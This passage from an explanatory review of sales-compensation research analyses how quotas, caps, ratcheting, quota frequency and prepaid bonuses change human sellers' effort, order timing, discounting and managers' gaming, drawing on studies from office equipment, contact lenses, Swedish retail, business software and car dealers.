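| One-third to two-thirds | +12.7 | +2.2 |
| Up to one-third | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Zero or less | −7.5 | +1.0 |
| **Annual quota** | | |
| 100% or more | +92.4* | −9.6 |
| Eleven-twelfths to 100% | +59.4* | −11.3 |
| Two-thirds to eleven-twelfths | +80.5* | −10.8 |
| One-third to two-thirds | +49.0* | −0.8 |
| Up to one-third | +22.6 | −2.6 |
| Zero or less | −25.8 | −6.0 |

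*An asterisk marks estimates that Steenburgh reports as statistically significant.*

The average seller sold $62,000 more than normal in December and $6,300 less than normal in January. By the formula, about 10% of the December rise came from moved orders and the rest from effort. Steenburgh couldn't distinguish the January dip from zero, and he concludes that bonuses mainly made people work harder.

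The evidence for no January dip is weaker than that conclusion suggests. His 90% interval for the average January change runs from a fall of $12,300 to a rise of $300, so some dip is much more likely than none. The averages also count small and large sales forces equally in estimating the typical response, and six sales forces are too few to estimate it precisely. The account managers, who sold the basic products, made up 1,512 of the 2,570 sellers. Among those who had sold at least two-thirds of their annual quota, January sales were $9,000 to $16,000 below normal. Those dips are distinguishable from zero and equal between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the December rises. Account managers therefore probably did move some orders from January to December, though far fewer than if the January dip had been as large as the December rise.

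Salespeople who had already passed the annual quota had a good reason to move orders from January into December. An order booked in December earned them the overachievement commission on top of the base commission, while the same order in January earned only the base commission.

### What the bonuses had to do with it

In both halves of the table, the largest rise is among sellers who had already met the quota and had no lump sum left to earn for that period, although Steenburgh presents his findings as a defense of lump-sum bonuses. These sellers still had reasons to continue, because a seller past her quarterly quota earned the base commission and moved closer to the annual bonus, and one past her annual quota earned the higher rate. At the drug company, where sellers who passed the bonus quota could earn nothing more that quarter, sales fell. This comparison suggests that effort after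 a quota depends on what the next sale pays.

Some of these sellers may also have been on a good run. A seller who is ahead after two months may have a large customer who is buying heavily, and her March sales would then be high under any plan. April sales were also above normal in this group. Under Steenburgh's formula, high sales in both months would mean these sellers worked much harder in March and also pushed orders out to April, which is an odd combination. A good run is a simpler explanation for both months.

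Another doubt concerns sellers who were far behind quota. Those with between one-third and two-thirds of their annual quota after 11 months sold $49,000 more than normal in December, though few could have hoped to sell the remaining third or more in one month. The resellers served mostly small and rural customers, and large corporations may have a stronger habit of buying in December. If so, Steenburgh's control misses some of this habitual buying, and his estimate of effort includes it.

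Sellers who had sold almost nothing in the period seem to have given up, as the three-month example predicts. Steenburgh couldn't distinguish the drop in their sales from zero when he averaged across sales forces, but the drop is clear among account managers, at about $30,000 in December. These account managers had net sales of zero or less for the year up to then. This unusual group may include people who had just taken over a territory or lost a large order to a cancellation. Still, their sales largely recovered the next month, which fits giving up better than a bad territory.

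### Why orders may have stayed put

Steenburgh expected that sellers could easily move orders here. They spent a lot of time with each customer, and many customers could have waited to buy because they were replacing old machines that still worked.

He considers two explanations for why sellers moved so few orders. Managers met each seller at least monthly to review every prospective customer, and many managers knew the customers personally, so a seller who delayed an order risked getting caught. But this explains only why sellers didn't delay orders, since managers had no reason to stop them from closing orders early.

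He favors the explanation that customers set the timing. If a customer has money to spend in December, the seller can close the deal then or lose it. The resellers' sales support this, because they peaked at the end of each quarter even without a quota. At the drug company, by contrast, sellers could influence when pharmacies ordered.

The absence of dips doesn't rule out moved orders. A seller could pull orders in from April and then work hard enough in April to replace them. She could also pull them from later months. The analysis treats February, May, August and November as normal months, so an order pulled from May into March lowers the estimate of a normal month. This makes March look better than it was, and April shows no dip. The problem matters most for expensive machines, which customers may spend months deciding to buy. The test also doesn't separate effort from discounting, because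 a seller can win a sale by cutting the price without causing a later dip.

A mistake in the adjustment for customers' habits would probably not reverse the result. Steenburgh estimates that these habits lower a seller's January sales by about $27,000. If a quarter of that amount came from moved orders instead, the January dip that remains after the adjustment would roughly double, but only to about a fifth of the December rise. Most of the rise would still have to come from something else, either sellers' effort or December buying that the adjustment misses.

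### Removing parts of the plan in a simulation

Since every seller worked under the same kind of plan, comparing their sales can't show how much each part of the plan contributed. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, 2013) estimates those contributions with a structural model, which is a model of how people make choices. Researchers use data on people's behavior to estimate what they care about, then predict what they would do under rules that nobody has tried. The figures below come from the 2013 draft, and some figures were revised in the version a journal published in 2014.

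They studied 348 sellers at what appears to be the same company, over the same three years. Sellers earned an average salary of about $3,600 a month and a commission of about 1.5%. They also got $1,500 for meeting each of the first three quarterly quotas, $4,000 for meeting the annual quota, and about 3% extra on revenue above the annual quota. There was no cap. Roughly half met the annual quota.

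In the model, a seller's monthly sales are the sum of demand that needs no effort, her own effort, and luck. Each month she chooses how hard to work by weighing the burden of effort, which rises with the square of effort, against the pay she expects it to bring now and later in the year. The researchers couldn't observe effort and the pay plan didn't change, so they used changes in each seller's sales as she moved closer to or further from a quota to infer how sellers respond to pay.

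One of the paper's examples shows why this can work. A seller's sales equal her effort, *e*. She earns 10 per sale plus a bonus of 30 for reaching 10 sales, and her disutility from effort is 2*e*². Without the bonus, her best effort is 2.5. If she has already sold 7, she raises her effort to 3 to reach the bonus. If she has sold 5, she raises it to 5. If she has sold nothing, reaching 10 would bring a disutility of 200, so she ignores the bonus and stays at 2.5. Under the same plan, her effort changes with how much she has already sold, and the size of the change shows how much she dislikes effort.

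The researchers first estimated how much effort sellers exert at each distance from their quotas, allowing for three groups of sellers. They then estimated how much sellers dislike effort and how patient they are, by looking for values that would make this behavior better for the sellers than small departures from it. Months without a bonus help the researchers estimate patience, because effort toward a quota in November is rewarded only in December.

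The sellers were impatient. In the simpler version of the model, they value pay or effort a month away at 91% of the same amount now, and a year away at about a third. Another version adds a tendency to put extra weight on the present, and there next month's amount counts for about 74% of the same amount today. A seller like that puts off hard work until the bonus month, which would produce a spike at the end of a quarter without any moved orders. But the second version fits only slightly better, with an average error of 10.7% instead of 11.0%.

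The model leaves out moved orders. To justify this, Chung and colleagues tested whether sellers who were closer to their quota a month before the quarter ended sold more in the first month of the next quarter. They reasoned that a seller with 40% of her quota would pull orders in, lowering next month's sales, while a seller with 80% would push orders out and raise them. They found no such relation. But a test for a straight-line relation can miss a pattern like the drug company's, where sellers at both extremes pushed orders out. The data also apparently come from the same company as Steenburgh's study, so the test adds little independent evidence.

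### Which parts helped which sellers

The three groups differ mainly in how much they sell. The weakest group has 32% of the sellers and meets its annual quota 30% of the time. The middle group has 47% and meets it 57% of the time. The strongest has 21% and meets it 64% of the time, despite having quotas about twice as high as the weakest group's. The table shows the simulated fall in revenue when the company removes parts of the plan and doesn't replace the lost pay:

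| Change | All sellers | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the quarterly bonuses | −4.6% | −10.0% | −4.5% | −2.0% |
| Remove the overachievement commission | −13.3% | −7.0% | −12.6% | −17.1% |
| Keep only the 1.5% commission | −20.8% | −17.9% | −21.0% | −21.4% |

The quarterly bonuses matter most to weak sellers. Without them, a weak seller has little reason to work hard early in the year and ends up too far behind to earn the annual bonus. When the quarterly bonuses are removed, simulated revenue falls by 2% even in December, when the annual bonus is still available. Chung and colleagues compare the quarterly quotas to regular tests that keep students on track for a final exam.

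These bonuses also look cheap. Given how often sellers met the quarterly quotas, the bonuses cost about $2,200 per seller per year. A 4.6% fall in revenue would be about $78,000 per seller, or $26,000 in gross profit at the 33% margin the paper assumes. Either the company should have been paying much larger bonuses or the model exaggerates their effect.

The overachievement commission matters most to the strongest sellers, who are the most likely to pass the annual quota and would otherwise have less reason to keep selling once they pass it. Chung and colleagues estimate that removing it would lower profit by about 2%, even after counting the money saved on commissions.

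The annual quota keeps a seller working after she has met a quarterly quota, because each extra sale also counts toward the year and protects her against bad luck later. But it also leads a seller who has had a poor year to give up in the last quarter. In the simulation, the first effect is larger. Replacing the annual quota with a separate quota for the fourth quarter lowers revenue, by 2.5% according to the paper's text and 4.2% according to its table. Keeping the annual quota but moving part of its bonus to a fourth-quarter quota lowers revenue by 1%, because although sellers who are behind work harder at the end of the year, everyone has less reason to work hard earlier.

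Most of the 20.8% fall in revenue under a plain commission occurs because sellers earn much less under that plan. If the company raises the commission until total pay matches the original plan, revenue is only 3.8% lower. Removing all the lump-sum bonuses lowers revenue by 9.3%, but by only 1.5% if higher commissions make up the lost pay. More than four-fifths of each effect therefore comes from how much the company pays, not from the shape of the plan. The 1.5% gap is close to the near-tie in the three-month example, though here the plan with bonuses brings in more revenue.

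Even that small advantage is uncertain, because no seller in the data worked without the bonuses. The model fits sales under the existing plan fairly well, but its predictions for other plans depend on sellers planning ahead as it assumes. It also leaves out sellers who would quit or never apply under a different plan. And because it treats effort as a single quantity, it can't show whether a quota makes sellers neglect other work.

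## Changing the quota: a contact lens maker and a Swedish retailer

Misra and Nair (2009; journal version 2011), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, modeled how 87 sellers at a large American contact lens maker responded to their pay over three years. The company then adopted a new plan based on their simulation and advice, whereas the office-equipment company never tried the plans that Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir simulated.

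The company's sellers visited eye doctors, who prescribe the lenses, and each seller had her own territory. Daljord, Misra and Nair (2015), in *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents*, describe the old plan. Sellers received a monthly salary and, at the end of each quarter, a commission on sales between a quota and a cap, so pay was flat up to the quota, rose steadily to the cap, and was flat above it. The sales count then reset to zero, and the company could change a seller's quota based on her results.

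The company could count visits but couldn't measure effort, since checking in with the receptionist and leaving counted as a visit. Sales were easier to interpret than at most companies, because sellers couldn't change prices, demand hardly varied with the season, and an online system recorded when each doctor's office ordered.

### Caps and ratcheting

A cap and a moving quota both discourage sales, but in different ways. Under a hypothetical plan that pays 5% on quarterly sales between a quota of $300,000 and a cap of $400,000, a seller who has reached the cap has no incentive to make another sale that quarter. Neither does one who has sold only $200,000 by the last week. Like the drug company's sellers in similar positions, both gain from push-out if the customer will wait.

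Ratcheting, which means raising a worker's future quota because past output was high, discourages even sellers who are between the quota and the cap. Suppose the company raises next quarter's quota by 40 cents for every extra dollar sold now. An extra $1,000 order then moves $400 of next quarter's sales below the quota, which costs the seller $20 in commission. For a seller who expects to finish next quarter between the quota and the cap, one more $1,000 order in the last week has these effects:

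| Sales so far | Commission now | Commission lost next quarter | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0 | $20 | −$20 |
| $350,000 | $50 | $20 | +$30 |
| $420,000 | $0 | $20 | −$20 |

The loss also continues beyond the next quarter. Suppose each new quota closes 40% of the gap between the old quota and the seller's actual sales. One extra $1,000 order then raises the next quota by $400, the one after by $240, the one after that by $144, and so on. These increases add up to $1,000, so a seller who stays long enough gives back the whole $50.

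She still gains a little, because the commission comes first and the losses come later. If she is about as impatient as the sellers in the office-equipment model, and values pay a quarter from now at 75% of pay today, the order is worth about $23 to her. At 95%, it is worth about $6. Ratcheting therefore discourages patient sellers most. The lens company's sellers had been there for nine years on average, long enough to learn how managers set quotas.

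*Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm* reports a field experiment at a Chilean beverage company in which sellers responded this way. The experiment changed the monthly goals of 53 sellers so that effort paid more in some product categories and less in others. Sellers who faced no ratcheting sold more in the categories where effort paid more, while those who expected their goals to rise steeply with past sales sold less in them.

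The size of the loss is less certain. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied a large Chilean beverage producer that restructured its sales force. They estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. They suggest that the loss depends on how strong the ratcheting is to begin with, which may explain why earlier estimates conflict.

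### Inferring effort from sales

Nobody had recorded how hard each seller worked. As in the office-equipment model, Misra and Nair inferred each seller's effort from how her sales changed with her distance from the quota and the months left in the quarter.

Suppose a seller averages $120,000 in sales in the last month of a quarter when the quota is within reach, and $90,000 when she has already passed the cap. Prices and seasons can't explain the gap, so the researchers attribute the $30,000 to effort and the scatter around each average to luck. They had monthly orders from each doctor, which was enough data to do this for every seller separately.

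They also estimated how each new quota the company set depended on the old one and on the quarter's sales. The estimate includes a random part, because sellers couldn't fully predict what managers would do.

Unlike the three-month example, the model allows for sellers who dislike risk. A seller's well-being in a month is:

expected pay − *r* × variance of pay − *d* × effort²/2

Here *r* is how much she dislikes risk and *d* is how much she dislikes effort. She also considers how today's sales affect future quotas. To estimate *r* and *d*, the researchers compared each seller's pattern of effort with 500 slight variations, simulating three years ahead from about 1,000 starting positions.

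They then simulated and compared new plans without ratcheting, because including it would have meant guessing what sellers expected from a new rule for updating quotas. They did not search for the best possible plan. Removing quotas raised simulated profit.

Like the office-equipment model, this one does not account for sellers moving orders between quarters. If a seller past her cap holds back $30,000 of orders and books them next quarter, the model treats this as a month of low effort followed by one of high effort. In Rigoglioso's (2011) account of the research for Stanford's business school, Nair says that sellers who have met their quota may postpone further sales. The simulation could therefore exaggerate the gain from removing the quota, because the postponed orders would have come anyway.

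### The lens company's new plan

The new plan started at the beginning of 2009. Misra and Nair report that revenue rose by 9%, or about $0.98 million a month, consistent with the $1 million in Rigoglioso's account. Revenue had therefore been about $11 million a month.

The old plan also made sales uneven within each quarter. Sellers eased off early in the quarter, and again later if they were far from the quota or close to the cap. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives*, the pattern was so regular that the researchers could predict a seller's sales for the rest of the quarter from her distance to the quota or cap. A constant commission should remove that pattern, and Misra and Nair say behavior changed as their model predicted.

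Accounts of the new plan differ. Rigoglioso describes it as having no quota, while Chicago Booth says only that it "focused less on quotas" and that the company modified the researchers' proposal. If the company removed the quota, it also ended ratcheting, because there was no quota left to raise. The 9% is therefore the combined result of several changes, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

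No sellers stayed on the old plan for comparison. The company regularly introduced new lenses, and these or market growth could have raised sales under any plan. The researchers regard 9% as conservative because the period after the change included a recession, which could have lowered sales. But people who need contact lenses still need them in a recession, so it may not have lowered sales much. Sellers past their cap in late 2008 could also have held orders until January, although that would have raised sales only briefly.

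Some of the gain could also have come from paying sellers more, as it could have at the drug company.

The lens result seems to conflict with the office-equipment simulation, in which quarterly bonuses raised revenue. But the office-equipment company paid uncapped commission on every sale, so a seller who missed or passed her quota still had a reason to sell. Nair says most sellers dislike quotas, and the new plan was popular, but he advises companies to study their own sales records before dropping quotas.

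### One commission rate for everyone

A company that removes its quotas still has to choose a commission rate. Daljord and colleagues used the estimates for 58 of the lens company's sellers to work out how much the company would lose by paying them all the same rate. A high rate suits a seller whose extra effort brings in many sales. It suits her less if she dislikes risk or her sales vary a lot, because the company then has to pay her more to accept an uncertain income.

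In their simulation, the company always pays a salary tailored to each seller plus a commission on all sales. (They scaled the dollar figures to protect the company's data.)

| Commission | Sellers kept | Typical rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each seller | 58 | 1.2% (median) | $60.6 million |
| Same for all | 58 | 0.5% | $55.8 million |
| Same for all | 51 | 0.9% | $59.2 million |

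A common rate costs the company about 8% of its profit. The company recovers most of that by dismissing seven sellers, because the best common rate for the others is higher. One of the seven is in the top tenth for both sales and profit, but his sales vary more than anyone else's, which lowers the best common rate.

Dismissing a seller costs the company little in this simulation because it keeps 95% of the sales that the territory would produce without any effort. Those sales average close to $1 million per territory in the model. The researchers found similar results with other assumptions about vacant territories. The simulation doesn't account for how dismissing a top seller affects the people who remain.

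### Daily quotas in Sweden

A company can also keep its quotas but reset the count more often. In the three-month example, where the seller makes at most one sale a month, a monthly bonus for one sale would be a commission. If the seller can make several sales per period, the two aren't equivalent, but shorter periods still bring a bonus plan closer to linear pay because past luck affects the seller's incentive for less time.

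The firm that tried daily quotas in *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, by Chung and Narayandas, was a Swedish electronics chain with 94 stores and about 350 salespeople. Its average product cost a little over $20. It paid a salary plus a commission that depended on average sales per hour:

| Average sales per hour | Commission on all sales |
|---|---|
| $140 | 0.27% |
| $180 | 0.67% |
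| $200 | 0.9% |
| $235 | 1.5% |
| $250 | 2.0% |

Since the higher rate applied to all sales in the period, pay jumped at each level. For someone working 180 hours a month, reaching average sales of $250 an hour added $225 at once. In May 2015, the chain began calculating the average each day instead of each month but did not change the rates or levels.

Five stores with 26 salespeople stayed on monthly quotas for comparison. Managers thought it unfair to pay colleagues under different plans, so they kept the group small and limited the comparison to about a month. The paper describes the assignment as random, but the researchers chose the five stores with managers' help, looking for ones that were typical of the chain and not too close to other stores.

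Sales per hour rose 10% in the stores that switched and 9% in those that didn't, which suggests a gain of about 1%. The paper's regression gives 4.9%. It tracks the logarithm of each salesperson's daily sales, so a 10% improvement counts the same for a weak seller as for a strong one, even though the weak seller's brings in less money. The 1% figure is probably closer to the effect on the chain's total sales.

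The estimates for weak and strong sellers differ sharply. The table divides salespeople into quarters by their sales per hour before the change, with the estimates converted from logarithms:

| Group | Sales per hour | Items per hour | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | +18% | +21% | −2%* |
| Second quarter | +7% | +11% | −3% |
| Third quarter | +2%* | +5%* | −3% |
| Strongest quarter | −3%* | +2%* | −5% |

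*An asterisk marks estimates less than two standard errors from zero.*

Chung and Narayandas conclude that daily quotas kept weak sellers from giving up late in the month. But some of the weakest quarter of salespeople had probably just had a bad spell and would have improved anyway, and some of the strongest quarter had probably been lucky. The regression doesn't remove this effect, because it compares each quarter of the salespeople with the whole control group.

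The timing within the month is better evidence, since recovery from a bad spell should show up in both halves. The weakest quarter gained about 15% in the last 15 days and 6% in the first 15. That fits the researchers' explanation, but each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so the difference could be chance.

The strongest sellers sold less in the first half of the month under daily quotas. Chung and Narayandas think these sellers gave up after a slow morning, when they could no longer reach a good rate that day. Under monthly quotas, an afternoon's sales would still have counted toward the month. The researchers had no hourly sales data to check this explanation.

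Daily quotas also changed how much people earned for the same sales, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose two salespeople work ten-hour days, and their whole month looks like these two days:

| | Sales per hour, day one | Sales per hour, day two | Two days' commission, monthly quota | Two days' commission, daily quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker seller | $100 | $270 | $25 | $54 |
| Stronger seller | $200 | $310 | $102 | $80 |

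The weaker seller now gets the top rate on her good days, and her bad days no longer lower that rate. The stronger seller used to get the top rate every day and now loses it on bad days. Weak sellers may have worked harder partly because effort on a good day paid them far more than before.

### Cheaper goods

In every group, salespeople sold more items at a lower average price. The strongest salespeople sold about 2% more items at prices about 5% lower, so their revenue fell slightly. A plausible reason is that an expensive product takes longer to explain, and the customer may go home to think about it. Over a month, a seller can make up for some failed attempts, but one long conversation without a sale can make her miss a daily quota.

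The researchers say the shift hurt profits. This is likely if expensive products carry higher margins, as they assume, but their estimates cover prices, not margins. Managers had worried that daily quotas would lead to pushy selling and more returns, especially since a return didn't reduce the seller's pay. But returns fell from 6.5% to 6.2% of sales in the stores that switched, and rose from 5.2% to 5.4% in the others.

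*The Effects of Quota Frequency* (Chung, Narayandas and Chang, 2021), the published version of the study, adds a theory of how the length of a quota period affects both effort and the choice of products. Chung's later research suggests that the best length depends on the sales force. Blumberg's *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that companies with many high performers do better with longer periods, and that the period should match the time it takes to make a sale.

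### Removing the quota or resetting it

The two companies had different problems. The Swedish chain had no cap, since its top rate applied however much a person sold, and it used the same sales levels for everyone instead of raising them for people who did well. The main problem with its monthly plan was that it discouraged people who had fallen too far behind to reach a better rate. Daily quotas let them start over each day, but also gave everyone a deadline every day instead of every month.

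At the lens company, resetting the count more often would have left the cap in place and could have made ratcheting worse. In the earlier example, the seller who values pay three months from now at 75% of pay today keeps about $23 of the $50 commission on an extra order. If the company applied the same updating rule every month instead of every quarter, she would keep only about $10, because the higher quotas would arrive sooner. Shorter periods help only if the company also stops using each period's sales to set the next quota.

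## Gaming near the threshold: software discounts, managers' quotas and car dealers' bonuses

A seller who cuts the price to bring a January order into December costs the company far more than one who changes only the date. Larkin (2014) found in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* that sellers at a leading business software vendor often cut prices this way. This is a form of gaming, which means raising a measured result, or the pay that depends on it, in ways that don't help the company.

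### Discounts at a software vendor

The vendor sold large systems to other businesses. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), whose author had worked in the industry, the data cover nearly 8,000 deals that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%.

Sellers earned a commission whose rate rose with their sales, and their sales total reset to zero each quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007), a blog summary of an early draft, gives typical rates of 2% for a seller with $100,000 in sales, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and up to 25% at $8 million.

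To see how such a plan affects the timing of sales, suppose a seller earns 2% on her first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 5% on the next $500,000. She has two customers, each ready to pay $500,000, one this quarter and one next.

| | Her commission | Vendor's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One deal in each quarter | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both deals this quarter | $35,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both this quarter, one at 20% off | $30,000 | $900,000 |

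The first deal of a quarter earns her $10,000 and the second earns her $25,000, so she wants both in the same quarter. If the later customer will sign early only for a 20% discount, offering it still earns her $10,000 more, but the vendor loses $100,000 in revenue. She would gain by offering any discount below 60%.

On a linear commission of 3.5%, the two deals would pay her $35,000 in total no matter when they closed. The 20% discount would cost her $3,500, and her only gain would be getting paid a few months sooner.

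Uncapped pay is therefore not necessarily linear. A seller on this plan always earns more by selling more, but how much she earns from another sale depends on what else she has sold that quarter. Only a constant commission rate removes both the incentive to spread deals across quarters, which a cap creates, and the incentive to pile them into one, which an accelerating commission creates.

For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the seller would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Sellers agreed to significantly lower prices when closing in that quarter earned them more. According to the blog summary, 75% of sales fell on the last day of a quarter and 5% on the first. Kwak adds that discounts were largest at the beginning and end of the quarter. This pattern makes sense because a seller having a good quarter gains by pulling deals forward into it, while one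 having a bad quarter does better to delay a deal until the next and may have to compensate the customer for waiting.

A vendor could also have its own reasons to offer discounts at the end of a quarter. Customers who care most about price will wait for a discount, and those in a hurry will pay more, so a regular discount period lets the vendor charge the two groups different prices. Economists call this price discrimination. Larkin reports that robustness checks rule out this explanation. The comparison also helps rule it out, because a company-wide discount policy would not depend on how much a particular seller had already sold that quarter.

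A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry objected that, in their experience, most of these discounts happen because executives chasing quarterly results press sellers to close every possible deal. The reader added that a seller can rarely offer 30% off without approval from above. Equal pressure on all sellers would not explain why discounts varied with each seller's own gain. But managers may press hardest, and approve the most discounts, when a team is having a strong quarter and their own targets are close. Managers gaming their own targets could then be responsible for some of the discounts that look like sellers' gaming.

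Larkin estimates that the lower prices cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue. With about 1,100 deals a year at an average of $350,000, that would be roughly $23 million to $31 million a year. According to the blog summary, the loss was about as large as the vendor's entire commission bill.

This is the cost of the plan's effect on timing, but the plan may also make people work harder, partly by appealing to overconfident sellers. Managers at the vendor said they needed the plan to keep their best sellers, and a simple switch to linear pay would cut those sellers' pay. Suppose that in the example, sales above $1 million earn 8%. A star who sells $2 million then makes $115,000, and a colleague who sells $500,000 makes $10,000. A linear rate of 5% costs the vendor the same in total but pays the star $100,000 and the colleague $25,000.

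But the vendor could afford more than that. If ending the discounts saved as much as the vendor spends on commissions, it could give half the savings to its sellers by raising the linear rate to 7.5%. The star would then earn $150,000. This calculation assumes that everyone would sell as much under the new plan, which nobody tested. Kwak suspects that distrust is the larger obstacle, because experienced sellers would assume that any new plan was meant to cut their pay.

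### Managers with quotas of their own

Companies rely on managers to stop sellers from gaming a pay plan. At the office-equipment company, for example, managers reviewed each seller's prospective customers. But sales managers usually have quotas too, and their results are mostly the combined sales of their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied how this affects the way managers treat them.

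The data come from a company that sells online software for calculating sales pay. They cover 7,492 managers and 61,092 of their direct subordinates at 244 firms between 2008 and 2011. Pay plans differed across firms, but employees who met a quota typically received a lump sum or began earning a commission. On average, variable pay was about half of base pay for both managers and sellers.

Both groups finished just above their quotas far more often than just below, with nearly four quotas beaten by less than 5% for every one missed by less than 5%. Economists call this clustering at a threshold "bunching". Benson leaves out the 7% of cases in which a manager's quota was the sum of the subordinates' quotas, so the bunching among managers isn't simply a result of their subordinates each reaching a quota.

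Bunching shows that people respond to the threshold, but not how. Honest effort to reach a quota, like that of the seller in the three-month example, also produces bunching. Benson therefore looked at managers' decisions about whether to replace a weak seller and whether to lower a seller's quota.

#### Keeping a weak seller until the year ends

Replacing a seller lowers sales for a while. Benson's interviewees said that a new hire who sells to businesses typically needs six to twelve months to reach full productivity, so a weak but experienced seller may sell more this quarter than a talented beginner.

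Suppose a manager needs $60,000 from one territory in the last quarter to meet her annual quota. The weak seller there will bring in $80,000. A recruit would bring in $20,000 while learning the job and $120,000 a quarter after that. If the manager earns a 1% commission on her team's sales, replacing the weak seller costs her $600 now and earns her an extra $400 a quarter once the recruit is trained. If she also gets a $10,000 bonus for meeting the annual quota, replacing the seller now costs her $10,600, so she waits until the new year. A manager who is sure to meet her quota with either seller, or to miss it with either, doesn't have this reason to wait.

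Benson defined poor performers as the bottom 25% of sellers in a given job, after adjusting for experience. For each one, Benson then estimated whether the manager would meet the annual quota with and without that seller's sales in the last quarter.

| Manager's position | Turnover among poor performers |
|---|---|
| Meets the quota only if the seller stays | 5.6% |
| Misses the quota either way | 18.6% |
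| Meets the quota either way | 22.2% |

Benson describes these as monthly rates, but they seem high for sales forces where 47% of people leave in a year. The large gap between the groups matters more than the rates themselves.

Part of the gap could have a cause other than gaming. A seller who brings in more is more likely to make the difference between meeting and missing a quota, so the first row probably contains the better sellers among the poor performers, whom managers would have less reason to replace at any time of year. But in the first month of the new fiscal year, turnover was substantially higher among the sellers whom managers had needed to meet their quotas than among the others. That jump would not have happened if managers had kept them only because they were better.

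Benson also tested whether business conditions at the firm explained the result. If they did, turnover should also have dipped when a different manager at the same level was close to quota. It did dip slightly, but the dip disappeared after Benson excluded sellers whose own manager needed them.

Benson estimates that turnover among poor performers in the last quarter was 15% lower than it would have been if managers had ignored their own quotas. The paper's summary describes this as 15% of retentions, which overstates the effect. If 20 of every 100 poor performers would otherwise have left, a 15% reduction means that 17 left. The three extra people retained are less than 4% of the 83 who stayed.

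#### Lowering a seller's quota

When a seller has fallen too far behind to meet a quota, lowering it can give them a reason to work again. But firms usually let managers do this only for reasons outside the seller's control, because sellers who expect a reduction may hold back early in the year to get one.

Managers lowered their sellers' quotas more often when they were close to their own. In the tenth and eleventh months of the fiscal year, sellers were more likely to get a reduction if their manager was on course to finish at 100% to 105% of quota than if the manager was heading for 75% to 90% or 110% to 125%. The pattern did not appear in the last month, perhaps because a lower quota then had little time to raise sales. Benson attributes 13% of the reductions in the tenth and eleventh months to managers who were within 10% of their own quota.

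These reductions may also explain some of the bunching among sellers. A seller can finish just above her quota because she worked to reach it or because her manager lowered it to just below her sales.

Benson does not estimate what these practices cost the firms. Lowering a quota may even have helped some of them by getting a discouraged seller to work again. Keeping weak sellers is more clearly harmful, because only about a fifth of the missing departures took place early the next year, and the rest never happened. Poor performers met 31% of their quotas, compared with 60% for everyone else, and each held a territory that a better seller could have had. But a low ranking may reflect a bad territory rather than a bad seller, and in those cases keeping the person cost the firm nothing.

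In Benson's model, a small linear commission with no bonus is enough to make managers replace weak sellers at the right time. A firm that wants to keep its quotas could instead lower a manager's quota whenever she hires someone. That would remove her reason to delay, but she would also worry less about losing good people.

### Car dealers paid in advance

American car manufacturers sell through independent dealers. They can't tell the sales staff what to do or set the final price, so they pay the dealers bonuses instead. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, studied one manufacturer's plan, which had separate monthly targets for two groups of models. Each target was the dealer's average sales in the same calendar month over the previous four years.

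| Sales as a share of target | Bonus per car, large-bonus models | Bonus per car, small-bonus models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100% | $0 | $0 |
| 100% to 110% | $100 | $100 |
| 110% or more | $700 | $800 |

The two groups are named for the total bonus. The rate per car was slightly higher for the small-bonus models, but dealers sold fewer of them, so the total was smaller.

The rate applied to every car in the group that month, so for a dealer with an average target, the car that reached 110% brought in about $22,300 for the large-bonus models and $12,000 for the small-bonus ones. For the largest dealers, it could bring in more than $200,000. Dealers told the researchers that the 100% level hardly mattered, and their results bunched above 110% even before the experiment.

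Dealers could reach that level by advertising more, supervising their sales staff more closely or selling at a loss. They could also rush one customer's paperwork before the month ended and delay another's until after it, or steer customers from one group of models to the other.

#### Making the bonus feel like a loss

The manufacturer wanted to pay the bonuses at the start of the month and take back whatever dealers failed to earn. The idea came from research on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Dealers should therefore work harder to keep money they already have than to earn the same amount later.

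The researchers persuaded the company to run an experiment first, and 294 of the program's 1,227 dealers agreed to take part. From May 2017, 140 of them received the money in advance for four months, while the other 154 still received it afterward. The researchers assigned whole market areas at random so that close competitors would be on the same plan, though the company had them change four assignments because of competition between neighbors. The two groups could earn the same bonuses, which came to about $66 million.

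Prepayment did not raise sales. The table gives average monthly sales per dealer in the four months before the experiment and the four months after it started:

| | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large-bonus models** | | | |
| Paid afterward | 39.4 | 41.1 | +1.7 |
| Paid in advance | 29.5 | 31.4 | +1.9 |
| **Small-bonus models** | | | |
| Paid afterward | 17.2 | 18.8 | +1.6 |
| Paid in advance | 15.1 | 14.2 | −1.0 |

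After controlling for the dealer and the month, the researchers found that dealers paid in advance sold 2.31 fewer cars a month than they otherwise would have. *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (Miller, 2024), an account from Pierce's university, reports a 5% fall, which is about 2.31 cars a month for an average-sized dealer in this group. The researchers' percentage model gives a fall of 3.8%. They estimate the lost revenue at $45 million over the four months.

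The evidence for an overall fall is fairly weak. If prepayment had no effect, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger for car models with small bonuses. The percentage model gives a fall of 15.4% for these, and a gap that large would arise by chance 1% of the time. The two groups of dealers also differed at the start, because the six largest dealers were all in the group paid afterward. Five of them were in one market area, but leaving out that area and its matched partner hardly changes the results.

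#### Neglecting the smaller bonus

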